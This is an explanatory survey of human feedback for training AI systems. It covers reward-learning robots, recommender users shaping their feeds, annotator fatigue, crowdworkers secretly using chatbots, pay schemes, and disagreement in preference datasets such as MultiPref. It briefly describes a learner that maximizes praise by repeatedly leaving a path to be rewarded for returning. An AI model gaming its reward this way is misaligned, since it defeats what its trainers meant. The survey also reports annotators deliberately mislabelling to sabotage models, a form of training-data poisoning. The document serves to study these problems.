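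Feedback of this kind can mislead a program that treats each reward as a numerical score. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, rewarding it many times in quick succession. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a lower score for staying still than the earlier burst, so it now predicted a higher score for driving forward.

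COACH uses feedback to adjust behaviour directly instead of treating it as a score, so any reward makes an action more likely and any punishment makes it less likely. It taught a robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while another method, TAMER, taught only the three simplest. The trainer in these tests was one of the researchers who developed COACH, and knew which teaching strategies it could use.

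Ratings of chatbots may have the same problem. Someone used to a poor chatbot might give a thumbs-up to an answer that would disappoint someone used to a good one, and one person's standards may rise as the model improves. A company that pools ratings from different months would then be combining ratings based on different standards. Asking people to choose between two answers should reduce the problem, because they compare the answers with each other rather than with earlier models they remember.

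Trainers may also use rewards to communicate what they want. *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people did this and continued even when it hindered learning. A trainer who praises a dog for returning to the path means "that's better", but a program that simply maximizes praise can learn to keep leaving the path so that it is praised for each return.

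### Why feedback fades

If people mainly reward improvement, they will give less feedback as the learner gets better. Suppose the dog takes the best route half the time and walks through the green squares otherwise. Its usual behaviour is worth 5, so taking the best route has an advantage of 5. Once it takes the best route 90% of the time, the advantage is only 1, and when it always does so, the advantage is zero. This is harmless for COACH, which doesn't change the learner's behaviour when there is no feedback.

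An early example was Cobot, a program in the text-based online community LambdaMOO, whose members taught it which actions to take. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that 254 users gave the program 3,171 rewards and punishments over five months. That is about 12 per person, even though these users had to share their chat rooms with Cobot and so had a stake in its behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues note that Cobot became harder to train because feedback dwindled.

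They also point out that trainers may get tired. Someone who stops responding may be satisfied, exhausted or no longer interested, and the developer can't tell which. Satisfaction can't fully explain why the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback. People who saw their agent's past scores kept giving feedback for much longer than people who saw only the game, although their agents played at least as well. The same ambiguity affects chat products, where most answers get no reaction.

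### Paying for the trained model's performance

In *Mastering the Dungeon*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) paid Mechanical Turk workers a bonus based on how well their agent did, unlike the trainers in the experiments above. Each worker trained a pet dragon in a text adventure game by choosing a short series of actions and writing a command that should produce it. For example, "enter the bedchamber and toss your armor on the bed" stood for walking to the bedroom, then taking off a helmet and chestplate and putting each on the bed.

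To measure each worker's contribution, Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 30 workers in a round, using that worker's examples plus a shared pool from earlier rounds. They tested each model on the other 29 workers' commands and on a shared test set. The workers whose models scored highest got a bonus, and everyone's examples then went into the shared pool.

This scoring makes it hard to win by cheating. Someone who writes bizarre commands to make the other dragons fail also has to train their own dragon on them. Someone who writes very easy commands teaches their own dragon nothing new and raises the others' scores. The best strategy is to write commands slightly beyond what the model can already do and similar to what other people would write.

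For comparison, Yang and colleagues recruited new workers and paid them per example, keeping the total cost the same. Over five rounds, the competition produced data that trained better models, with both model designs they tried. Though limited, this is the best evidence here that a financial stake in the result improves teaching.

But the bonus was only one of several differences. The competing workers also saw a leaderboard, and whenever they added an example, the software showed them whether the model could already handle it. That feedback alone could have kept them from wasting effort on easy commands. Yang and colleagues found that both the engaging format and the match between the examples and the model's ability contributed to the result. To isolate the effect of the money, they would have needed to give everyone the leaderboard and the feedback but pay the bonus to only a random half.

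The method also becomes less precise as the pool grows. If each worker writes ten examples, the pool contains 1,200 by the fifth round, some of them reserved for testing. A worker's own ten then make little difference to their dragon, so luck probably plays a larger part in who wins. Training a separate large language model in full for each person would also be far too expensive. The workers were writing examples with correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether a bonus would improve judgements of taste.

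### Teaching a recommender to suit oneself

Listeners have a stake in what a music service learns about their taste, even without being paid. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024) built a music player to find out whether this stake changes what people click. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them.

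The researchers told a random half of the participants that the player would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the others that it was learning what the general population likes. All the songs in the sessions were chosen at random, so any difference in behaviour between the groups had to come from what they had been told.

People who expected their own recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes in the second session and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to get through more songs and teach the player more. The effect on likes and dislikes was larger among people who used music services more than once a week (4.7) than among those who used them less often (1.5), presumably because frequent users care more about good recommendations.

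A personal stake increased the amount of feedback, but Cen and colleagues didn't measure whether the feedback was more accurate. In the website-rating experiment, promising paid workers a description of their own taste did not make their ratings more consistent. The two results are compatible because people can click more often without thinking harder about each click.

Before the second session, Cen and colleagues also told some people that the player would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second group 6.4, while people who were told nothing fell in between.

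People who received the instructions about listening time gave three fewer likes and dislikes than people who were told nothing, even though those instructions never mentioned likes. Some people may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but that explains this result less well. More surprisingly, the instructions had about the same effect whether or not people expected to get their own recommendations. People may therefore adapt their feedback to what they think a system records even when they have no personal stake in the result. If so, annotators and users of a shared chatbot might do the same.

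Afterwards, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use or "hide" things from them. About 47% described changing their behaviour to influence future recommendations, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions, and its results varied widely. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to say yes.

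Some participants described exaggerating their feedback to help the system. One gave a thumbs-up to a song by the punk band Blink-182, explaining, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". Although the vote misstated the participant's opinion of the song, it was a useful way to request more punk. Similarly, the person who made one paperclip and one staple did so to show a robot that they valued the two almost equally.

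Other people conceal what they like. Some avoid giving a thumbs-up to songs they enjoy because they don't want a feed full of similar ones, while others use private browsing or keep separate accounts. One participant mostly reverses the like and dislike buttons on YouTube to stop the site from inferring their preferences. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, found similar habits in interviews with 34 users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. People deliberately clicked, searched or skipped to make their feeds more relevant or more varied.

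A recommender that serves one person can learn to interpret that person's exaggerations, because the same person keeps responding to its recommendations. If the Blink-182 fan's false vote brings more punk and the fan enjoys it, the fan got what they wanted. When votes are pooled to train a model for everyone, the same vote counts as evidence that the song is good. Hidden enjoyment is harder to correct for in either case, because a listener who hides that they liked a song leaves the same record as one who was indifferent to it.

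## Paid annotation in practice: fatigue, shortcuts and pay systems

Most of the experiments on pay and teaching took each person an hour or less. Annotators who produce training data may repeat one task for months, which gives them time to get tired, find shortcuts and learn the lowest standard of work their employer will accept.

### Months of work on Mechanical Turk

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, looked for signs of fatigue in about nine million annotations from Mechanical Turk. Workers described parts of photographs, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were correct. They earned about $6 an hour, and a few of them did most of the work. The busiest 1% of those writing descriptions, about 27 people, completed nearly a quarter of the tasks. Hata and colleagues estimate that each spent the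 equivalent of 45 eight-hour days on the work.

The researchers compared each person's accuracy at the start and end of their work, including only people who had completed at least 100 tasks, or roughly five to seven hours of work.

| Task | Long-term workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
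| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Hata and colleagues found an average drop of 1.5%, which was not statistically significant, and even smaller changes in the individual tasks. The people who checked answers also got about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4.

A description or answer counted as accurate if most of the other workers who saw it thought it was true. But a true description can still be nearly useless. Workers' writing became slightly more repetitive over time, and a few people ended up writing much the same sentences, vague enough to fit almost anything, for every picture. By the researchers' definition, this was about 7% of those describing images and 2% of those writing questions. The accuracy check couldn't catch this shortcut, just as a self-consistency check can't catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer.

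The economic models predict that people who are sure of passing an inspection will put in less effort until passing is no longer certain. Hata and colleagues tested this on 1,134 new workers, who judged whether short descriptions matched parts of photographs. Each batch of 58 descriptions included three gold questions. To be sure of payment, some workers had to get 96% of their last 30 gold questions right, and others 70%. Within each group, some could see their score and the pass mark, and the rest learned only whether their work had passed.

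Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups. Workers who knew that 70% was enough still averaged about 94%. The 96% standard mainly changed who did the work. Workers who faced it didn't improve to meet it, but many left. Of the 267 who could see that standard and their own score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

This is good evidence that crowdworkers don't always do the minimum, but they had little reason to on this task. One of the false gold questions described a woman in a white dress as "a very tall sailboat", and getting it wrong would save little effort. In the proofreading experiments, where finding more mistakes took real effort, the threat of rejection did make people more careful. An annotator comparing two long legal answers could save ten minutes by skimming, so they would be much more tempted to do only enough to meet a loose pass mark.

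Hata and colleagues also found that a worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 percentage points on average. Assuming that every worker was average gave an error of 6.9 points. They suggest that employers identify good workers early and then check them less. That saves money as long as people keep working the same way, but it would miss someone who later started pasting the questions into a chatbot.

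### Three students and seven batches of tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a much steeper decline. Three students who were native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to determine. After some training, they worked through seven batches of 500 at the university's hourly rate.

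The three students' kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, this means that two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and about 68% by the end. Two of the students also repeated the same label in longer runs as the work went on, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches.

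The longer runs are weaker evidence than they seem. If tweets with the dataset's overall mix of labels arrived in random order, a careful annotator would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. The late runs are only slightly longer than that, and a few more neutral tweets in the later batches could explain part of the difference.

Working faster didn't explain the drop in agreement either. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement stayed high, and they had already stopped speeding up when it fell sharply in the fifth. Agreement depended much more on how close together in time the three of them labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart.

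Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and judge doubtful cases similarly. But the students mostly labelled the early batches close together in time and the later ones far apart, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from everything else that changed. Although the paper describes the students' work as independent, their near-perfect agreement on ambiguous tweets, reached within the same minute, raises the possibility that they were sitting together and talking.

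The cause may be simpler. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the last one stretched over a month as the end of the semester approached, so the students probably had more urgent work to do.

These results are compatible with those from Mechanical Turk because the students' task was harder. A tired person can still see that a zebra has stripes, but most of the students' disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral. That distinction is difficult even for a rested annotator, because Setswana political commentary is often indirect or ironic.

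The Mechanical Turk workers could also stop whenever they were bored or tired, and Hata and colleagues' figures come from people who had good approval records and liked the job enough to complete 100 tasks. Each student was expected to label every tweet in every batch, and nobody replaced a student who lost interest. With only three annotators, one person's drift affects two of the three pairs used to calculate agreement, whereas it would barely change an average over 657 people.

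Comparing chatbot answers under contract is probably more like the students' work, since many comparisons are close and projects have deadlines. But evidence from three students in exam season is not enough to determine how fast quality falls in such work.

### The order of the questions

Labels also depend on where a question comes in the session. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 Prolific workers to five versions of the same task, marking tweets that contained hate speech or offensive language. Each worker labelled up to 50 tweets for a fixed hourly wage.

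| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

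Annotators marked fewer tweets as offensive when they answered that question in the second half of the session rather than the first. Models also predicted those second-half labels less well, and Kern and colleagues suggest that tired annotators may have given worse answers. But hate speech labels did not become harder to predict in the second half, as they should have if fatigue were the only cause. Ordinary rudeness may also have seemed mild to annotators who had just looked for hatred in 50 tweets.

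The single-screen layout takes the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common. It also produced the fewest marks of either kind. A developer who asks annotators to rate two answers for truth, tone and safety before choosing between them might therefore collect different preferences from one who asks for the choice first, even if the annotators are equally diligent.

### Annotators who ask a language model

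An annotator who is tired or doesn't know the subject can now hand the task to a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a survey of researchers by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), cites two studies of how common this is. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models when producing text. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using one to answer open-ended questions.

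Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for written answers, 44 had noticed some that came from a language model. The share was higher (60%) among researchers with more than five years' experience, so some of those who noticed none may have missed them. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

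Researchers mostly spotted workers' use of AI through a machine-like writing style or suspiciously fast work. Nine of the 44 researchers learned of it because workers told them. Nearly all of the 44 had expected it, and most of those encountered it despite precautions such as warning people not to use AI or disabling copy and paste. Afterwards, 57% excluded at least some of the suspect answers, while 14% kept some without special treatment.

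All of these figures concern written text, whereas preference data consists largely of clicks. Workers may use AI less often for comparisons, because clicking is less work than writing. But employers would find it much harder to detect, because a click has no writing style and a worker who pastes two answers into a chatbot can wait a plausible length of time before choosing.

Some professional annotators also use AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two contractors said that colleagues had been fired for using AI, and one said this happened all the time. A contractor who had been fired told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", and said they felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which employed two of the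 contractors, said that it bans the use of language models and immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

Dismissals show that some annotators use AI, but they don't establish how many. The count leaves out anyone the employer fails to catch, and it may include people wrongly dismissed because their natural style resembles a chatbot's.

#### How suggestions change human labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how seeing a model's judgements affects people's own. In a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses recorded in advance, 410 Prolific workers read excerpts from community discussions and chose which themes applied. In the main part, the excerpts came from New York conversations about vaccines and health during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, choosing from 20 themes such as family influence or mistrust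 of vaccines. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

When people worked alone, their majority choices overlapped with GPT-4's suggestions by 40%, but the overlap rose to 81–87% when they saw the suggestions first. Telling them on the form that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Suggestions from the open model Llama raised the overlap less, to 65%.

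The workers weren't obviously being lazy. They spent at least as long on each excerpt as workers who saw no suggestions, although some of that time went to an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They did no worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task, and they felt more confident in their answers. They probably read the excerpt, looked at the suggestion and found it reasonable, which is easy to do when several answers are defensible.

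Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade the model that had made the suggestions, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The same model, GPT-4, scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. The conclusions about the New Yorkers also changed. People working alone found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people who saw GPT-4's text suggestions found 19.

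The researchers showed these suggestions openly, so the experiment doesn't measure how people behave when they use AI secretly. Someone who consults a chatbot to save time presumably follows its suggestions at least as closely as someone who has been asked to check them.

Suppose 60% of careful people prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% of annotators secretly let a chatbot choose. If the chatbot always picks A, the recorded share for A is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3, or 72%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores grows from 0.41 to 0.94, so the reward model treats a mild preference as a fairly strong one. If the chatbot always picks B, A's share drops to 42% and the reward model scores B higher.

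When annotators rely on a chatbot, what a developer calls human feedback is partly another model's opinion. Adding more annotators doesn't help if they all ask the same chatbot, because copies of one judgement add no information. Developers who treat high agreement as a sign of quality can end up preferring these labels, since people who follow the same model agree with one another more often. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five annotators agreed on 8% of labels without model suggestions and on 28–38% with them.

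When annotators use chatbots, the harm depends on what the labels are for. If a chatbot helps a lawyer who is comparing answers find a real case that one of them misquotes, the label may improve. But developers who want to learn what people like about a poem, or whether a model has become too flattering, need opinions that a chatbot hasn't influenced.

### Buying judgements by the task and by the hour

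AI companies get much of this work through suppliers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that recruit people to train models for companies such as OpenAI and Meta.

In *Incentive Structures*, an undated guide for customers, Mercor recommends paying annotators by the hour. It argues that people paid per task rush through the instructions, take shortcuts and skip hard tasks for easy ones. Per-task rates are also awkward to manage because each change to the instructions changes how long a task takes, so the supplier has to set a new price. Mercor claims that many leading laboratories have switched to hourly pay, and that saving 10% on each example isn't worth the risk of having to retrain a model on better data.

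Mercor has a financial interest in this advice because it charges a fixed percentage of what annotators earn, so higher wages and longer hours both increase its income. It acknowledges that suppliers paid this way may recommend overqualified people. Still, its argument fits the randomised experiment with the planet hunters, in which paying by time produced more careful work but cost more.

The main drawback of hourly pay is that people may work slowly, and Mercor suggests several remedies. Customers can track time with software such as Hubstaff, investigate anyone who is unusually slow, pay a bonus for each completed task or limit the paid time per task. The last two bring back some of the problems of piece rates. If an annotator earns $45 an hour and the limit is 30 minutes, a task that takes 50 minutes pays $22.50, or $27 an hour. Reading past the limit is unpaid, so the annotator has a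 reason to skim the answers that need the most thought. Mercor warns that such limits discourage people from taking complex tasks.

Time tracking has a similar weakness, because an annotator can have two answers open for 20 minutes without reading them.

Pay varies widely with the kind of knowledge a customer wants. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, reports a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 US data workers. A Mercor listing described in InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) offered experienced financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to examine how a model builds portfolios and plans retirements. The introduction to *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with Mercor's head, mentions poets paid $150 an hour.

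| Work | Hourly pay | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| General data work in the US | $15 | Median reported by surveyed workers |
| Copywriting | $45 and up | Advertisement that led Katya to Mercor |
| Financial advice | $90–150 | Job listing |
| Poetry | $150 | Interview with the supplier's head |
| Law | $400 | Recruiters' advertisements |

Advertised rates are what companies offer to attract applicants. They don't show how many hours of work people get, and few people earn the highest rates.

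### Rubrics and reviewers

Experts increasingly write rubrics instead of comparing pairs of answers. In a feature for *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*, Josh Dzieza explains that no program can check a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write down what a good one looks like. Katya's story, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese, comes from the same feature.

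A rubric for retirement advice might give three points for asking about debts and two for allowing for inflation. An AI judge can then use the rubric to score thousands of answers without another human opinion. This makes good use of expensive experts, but a mistake in the rubric does more damage than a careless choice between two answers, which spoils only one record. If the adviser who writes the rubric forgets to include fees, every answer scored with it teaches the model to ignore them.

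Suppliers therefore add layers of review. Each rubric task on Katya's project took several hours, and other workers then checked the result. On the OpenAI projects that Cox describes, some contractors review others' work and look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. One internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection tools, which it calls unreliable, or AI of any kind, including Grammarly.

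Reviewers must also keep their reasons for suspecting AI use to themselves, so that annotators can't learn what to hide. An honest annotator therefore can't answer the charge, and may be safest writing less fluently or working more slowly than they naturally would.

### What workers describe

In the Communications Workers of America's survey with the campaign group TechEquity, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. If they are right, the developer is getting the rushed work associated with piece rates even though it pays by the hour.

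Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, or $435 a week. For someone who also waited eight unpaid hours a week, the effective wage would be about $11.75 an hour.

Work often ends without warning. Katya's managers paused her first project two days after she started and cancelled it within the week, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat. When Mercor offered her another job, the introductory call began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening, and she worked until she had to sleep. An annotator in that position has a strong incentive to work as many hours as possible before the project ends, even though the quality of the last few may suffer.

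In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Fowler (2026) describes 20 contracts with five platforms in eight months. In a passage quoted by Longreads, Fowler recalls being hired and dismissed on seven projects between February and April 2026, sometimes losing access to the software mid-task. Mercor responded that it tries to give people as much notice as possible when projects change.

The risk of sudden dismissal doesn't motivate careful work the way the threat of rejection did for the proofreaders. Katya couldn't have saved her project by writing better rubrics, so the risk of losing it gave her no reason to try harder. Where suppliers rank people by performance, the criteria may be equally hard to act on. Dzieza writes that each platform has its own "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

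Dzieza also met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month, and Katya enjoyed her first project. People with a grievance are more likely to contact a reporter or answer a union's survey, while satisfied workers may not want to risk breaking a confidentiality agreement. These accounts therefore can't show what share of annotators work under such conditions or how accurate their labels are. Workers who say they had too little time may have made more mistakes, or they may have worked unpaid to avoid them.

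Some of the annotators' complaints are more credible because Mercor, which supplies such workers, describes the same conditions and would have no reason to invent them. In its guide, Mercor warns customers that their instructions are almost certain to change within a month, and it recommends hiring annotators as contractors because the length of projects is hard to predict.

### Experts who train a possible replacement

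Many annotators expect to be worse off if the AI they train works well. In the union's survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. The financial advisers in Mercor's listing would refine systems meant to reproduce their own work. Futurism, citing *Wall Street Journal* interviews, describes a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor and joked to friends about training AI to take her job.

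Such people's stake in the model gives them a motive to make it worse. A lawyer could prefer the weaker of two legal answers, or write a rubric that is correct but leaves out what experienced lawyers look for. The customer would find the omission very hard to detect, since it hired the lawyer because it doesn't know what belongs in the rubric.

Cox found one person who admits to sabotage, an anonymous contractor who has worked for various AI companies. The contractor sometimes deliberately chose the worst answer to harm the models, and at other times chose at random out of inattention. The contractor felt guilty about the work at first but doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

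That is direct evidence that hostility can affect labels, but it comes from one person's account of their own work. Cox doesn't report that the contractor feared being replaced, so the motive may have been a more general dislike of AI. It is also unclear how many of the labels were deliberately wrong and how many were merely careless. Deliberately wrong labels distort the result twice as much as random ones. If 90% of careful annotators prefer answer A, its share falls to 86% when a tenth of all annotators flip coins instead, and to 82% when a tenth always choose the answer they think is worse.

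Self-interest alone gives most experts little reason to sabotage a model with bad labels. For example, 500 lawyers might be training a model that will cost each of them $50,000 in lost work if they all label honestly. If the loss shrinks in proportion to the share of bad labels, a lawyer who sabotages all their own labels personally saves $100, which they could earn in 15 minutes at $400 an hour. Even a small risk of losing the contract would outweigh that. All 500 would gain by sabotaging the model together, but each would rather leave it to the others. This is the same free-rider problem that weakens the incentive from a shared stake in a good model, but here it helps the developer.

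Angry annotators don't act on this arithmetic. Deliberately choosing the wrong answer takes no more effort than choosing the right one, and when the two answers are close in quality, nobody can prove the choice was deliberate. A single annotator can also have more influence than the example assumes, since a few people often do a large share of the work.

The people most opposed to AI may never take paid annotation work. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer Horgan (2026) describes an invitation to join Mercor's network as a moral dilemma. If most people who feel this way refuse, the remaining experts will be those who mind less or need the money more, and both groups have reason to keep their employer satisfied.

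An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could hire lawyers to compare legal answers, some with errors that any lawyer would notice, and tell a randomly chosen half of the lawyers that law firms will use the model to replace junior staff. They would tell the rest that it will help people who can't afford a lawyer. If the first group chose the faulty answers more often for the same pay, the difference would show how much having a stake against the model affects labels. The ultimatum-game experiments suggest that this effect is worth testing, because people there changed their choices at a cost to themselves once they believed an AI was learning from them.

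## The same judgements from crowdworkers, experts and the people concerned

A lawyer's labels are hard to compare with a crowdworker's when the two have judged different answers for different employers. But in a few datasets, different kinds of people judged the same answers. Most of these datasets compare experts with crowdworkers, and a few compare outsiders with the person the answer was written for.

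### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. According to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), all the annotators came from Prolific, and their education helped determine who counted as an expert. Both groups were paid and neither had a stake in the models, so comparing their judgements shows what knowledge adds, to the extent that education reflects knowledge.

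Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave the same label on 49.9% of the comparisons. Some of their disagreements were between a preference and a tie, which counts as a label. The two crowdworkers agreed with each other on about 55% of the comparisons on which the experts agreed. They presumably agreed less often on the rest, which were probably harder. Even if they picked one of the three labels at random there, their overall agreement rate would be about 44%. The crowdworkers were therefore probably about as consistent as the experts.

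To compare experts with crowdworkers, Jha used the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other, as did the two crowdworkers. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these, and the two groups named opposite winners on 9.2%.

Chance could produce much the same figures without any clash between expert and popular standards. Suppose all four judges come from a single population in which 65% of people prefer the first answer, 20% call a tie and 15% prefer the second. Any two of them would agree 48.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.20² + 0.15²). When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the pairs would still give different labels in 23% of cases and name opposite winners in 8%. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, and chance would explain less of the gap if many of them were easy. A better test would be whether an expert agrees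 with a crowdworker less often than with the other expert.

There is some evidence of a real difference between crowdworkers' and experts' judgements. Jha had three AI models judge a sample of the same comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. One possible reason is that the models were trained on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha could not test this without knowing their training data.

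The six models ranked in the same order with either group's labels, although individual win rates differed by up to 2.8 points. Jha estimates that if ten models were spread over the same range, switching judges would have an 86% chance of changing at least one model's rank.

Jha also analysed MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, where the benchmark's creators and recruited experts had judged some of the same answers. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparisons and named opposite winners on 8.5%. The creators presumably cared more about the benchmark than the experts did, but they also knew it better because they had designed it, so this analysis can't separate the effect of stake from that of knowledge either.

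### Why judges disagree

Zhang and colleagues examined how serious the disagreements in MultiPref were. In about 39% of all pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In 11%, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

They did the same for HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs of answers from the chip company Nvidia. Roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States scored the answers from 1 to 5, with three to five people scoring each pair. The difference between the two scores served as the preference. 24% of the pairs showed real disagreement, and 15% had strong preferences on both sides. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref.

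HelpSteer2's workers weren't necessarily better judges. People who score answers separately can give two answers a 4 even if they slightly prefer one, a preference that a direct comparison would reveal. The original public release of HelpSteer2 also left out the samples with the most disagreement, so developers who used it saw more agreement than there had been among the workers.

Zhang and colleagues then read a small sample of the disputed pairs and listed the likely causes. A pair could have several.

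| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace would make a better gift. One model replied with 356 words of factors to consider, and the other with 53 words saying that it depended on the person. The person buying the necklace would know which reply they wanted, but more care or expertise in jewellery would not help an annotator choose between the two.

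Errors are different because checking the facts can often settle the disagreement. They played a part in at most a quarter of the disputed pairs, which limits how much a bonus or a stake could increase agreement just by making annotators try harder. The researchers inferred these causes from the answers without asking the annotators, so the shares are rough. Annotators may also have agreed because they missed the same errors, and the table would leave out those pairs.

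Some disagreement comes from people changing their minds, since two people can't be expected to agree reliably on comparisons that one person judges differently on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% if they had called it slightly better.

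Disagreement can still be useful if the developer records it. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref and used agreement among the four annotators as a sign of how strong each preference was. This raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by three percentage points. Using the annotators' own statements of how strongly they felt raised it by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

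### Trained staff and the general public

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a small test in which the two groups of annotators differed much more in training. One group was made up of highly educated internal annotators who had been through several rounds of instruction, and the other of external annotators hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers from a model made by the Chinese company Baichuan, on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics.

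The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other had a preference. This test doesn't show which group was right when they differed.

Yan and colleagues also compared both groups with GPT-4 on 85 pairs, which they had picked mainly because the two groups had disagreed on them. GPT-4 matched the internal annotators on 64% of these pairs and the external ones on 44%. The external annotators would rarely have matched the internal ones on such pairs, so GPT-4 probably matched the internal annotators better than the external ones did. The paper implies the opposite by setting the 64% beside the 70% from the first test, as if people matched the experts better than the AI did.

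### Developers and the labellers they hired

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early RLHF paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used both hired contractors and themselves as judges. The contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then compared short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers gave the feedback themselves when they wanted to teach new behaviours. For example, they taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. The two groups worked on different tasks, so the paper can't show which judged better. It does suggest that people with a stake have a practical advantage, because they already know what they want.

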